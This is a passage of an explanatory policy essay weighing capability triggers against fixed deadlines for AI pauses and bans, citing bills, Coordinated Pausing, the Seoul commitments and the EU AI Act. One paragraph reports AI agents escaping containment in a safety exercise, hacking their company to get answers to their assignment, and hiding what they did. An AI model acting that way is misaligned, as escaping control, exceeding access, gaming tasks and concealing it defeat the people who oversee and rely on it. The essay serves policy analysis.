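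A company might avoid the trigger without disputing the number. It could test its models half-heartedly, which is why some safety policies promise evaluations that bring out a model's full abilities. It could withhold evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of what METR found most informative. Or it could divide research among several systems and claim that none of them alone had the forbidden trait. The department could prevent some of this by running the tests itself and requiring a company to show, before a large training run, that the new system would not have the trait, but the rule would then be closer to a licence than a trigger.

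Reason's more basic objection is that "greatly" doesn't apply to "automate". The sponsors say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so on that reading the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems as soon as it took effect. Some supporters may want that, but it would make the trigger an immediate ban. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the original bill, which doesn't define the term.

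*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a narrower duty that would also apply to competitors. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers are told and pause related work too. The developers then analyse the capability, add safeguards and resume only under certain conditions. This would ease the fear of losing ground to rivals that Sundar Pichai described in 2023. But a company would know that reporting a dangerous capability would pause related work across the industry, so it might test less thoroughly. American companies that joined such a scheme might also face the kind of antitrust claim that chatbot subscribers brought in September.

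### Is a trigger safer than a date?

A demand tied to a condition doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. A campaign that had tied its deadline to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of general AI would have had to move it later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, while a rule based on what a system can do would have needed no change.

The pause letter shows a problem with fixed periods, because its six-month pause would have interrupted few training runs. If the letter had asked each laboratory to pause for six months when it was about to train a model with more computing power than GPT-4, the request would have applied to more companies, and later, when they had more to give up. They would probably have refused that too, but a pause then would have been more useful.

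On the other hand, a trigger may come too late. In the Hugging Face incident, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). People learned that the agents could do this from the incident itself. A test that requires such proof is useless for the most dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to overthrow a government. Lawmakers can set the trigger earlier, as the bill does with its precursor traits, but then they will stop more systems that would have been harmless. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the downsides of stopping compare with the possible loss, as it did for the students salting roads.

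Campaigners also lose a way of holding governments to account when they ask for a condition instead of a date. The Statement on Superintelligence is more than 13 months old and there is still no worldwide prohibition, but no government has missed a deadline, because the statement didn't set one. Journalists can mark its anniversary, but they can't report that a deadline has passed, as they did with the pause letter. This spares both the Future of Life Institute and governments some embarrassment.

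The better choice depends on whether the people receiving the demand control the timing. A government can decide when to open a testing office or publish a standard, so a date is reasonable for those tasks and makes delay visible. Nobody can schedule the arrival of a dangerous capability, so a restriction on it should depend on evidence, with a safety margin in case tests miss something.

### Which combinations have people tried?

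The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill in the US Senate, would combine a condition with a date. The energy secretary would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part, and could not deploy those systems unless they complied. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to Congress.wiki. The Senate has not debated the bill, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, so the 90 days have not begun and nobody has tested the design.

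Companies tried a voluntary version in their Seoul promises, combining a date for publishing safety frameworks with a threshold for holding back risky models. Outsiders could easily tell whether a company had met the date, but the threshold is much harder to check because the company does much of the measuring. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, accuses Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of promising to halt at a danger point without backing it up. Sanders was promoting a ban at the time, but the complaint fits the weakness of a trigger that the company controls.

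The European Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk rules apply once standards were ready, or by a fixed date at the latest. The Parliament and the member states kept only the date, perhaps because companies can plan more easily around a known day than around an announcement that could come at any time.

A date with a stated consequence has the best record of these combinations. EU legislators changed the AI Act days before its high-risk duties would have taken effect, and the landmine negotiators let only supporters of a ban vote on the treaty. In both cases the people who set the date also controlled the process. The red-lines campaign can't impose a penalty on governments, but a legislature could. For example, it could pass a law that automatically pauses large training runs if regulators have no testing rules by a certain day. None of the AI campaigns described here has won such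 a law.

Review dates have worked outside frontier AI. Amazon's one-year ban on police use of its face-recognition software forced the company to decide publicly what to do when the year ended, and it extended the ban. In the ozone talks, the prospect of regular reviews made modest first controls easier to accept. An undated pause on AI would also need reviews if it relied on a computing threshold. The Centre for Future Generations argues that regulators must lower such thresholds periodically, because better algorithms and hardware let developers build equally capable systems with less computation. The law would also have to specify what happens if officials never carry out the review. Companies would gain from delay if the pause then lapsed, but would have a reason to press for a decision if it continued.

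In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had the support of 1,386 employees by November (Pielemeier, 2026, *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*). Somebody would still have to decide when a slowdown was necessary, but the request could set a date for the preparations alone. For example, the government could promise to have the tools ready by the end of 2027 without predicting when it would use them.
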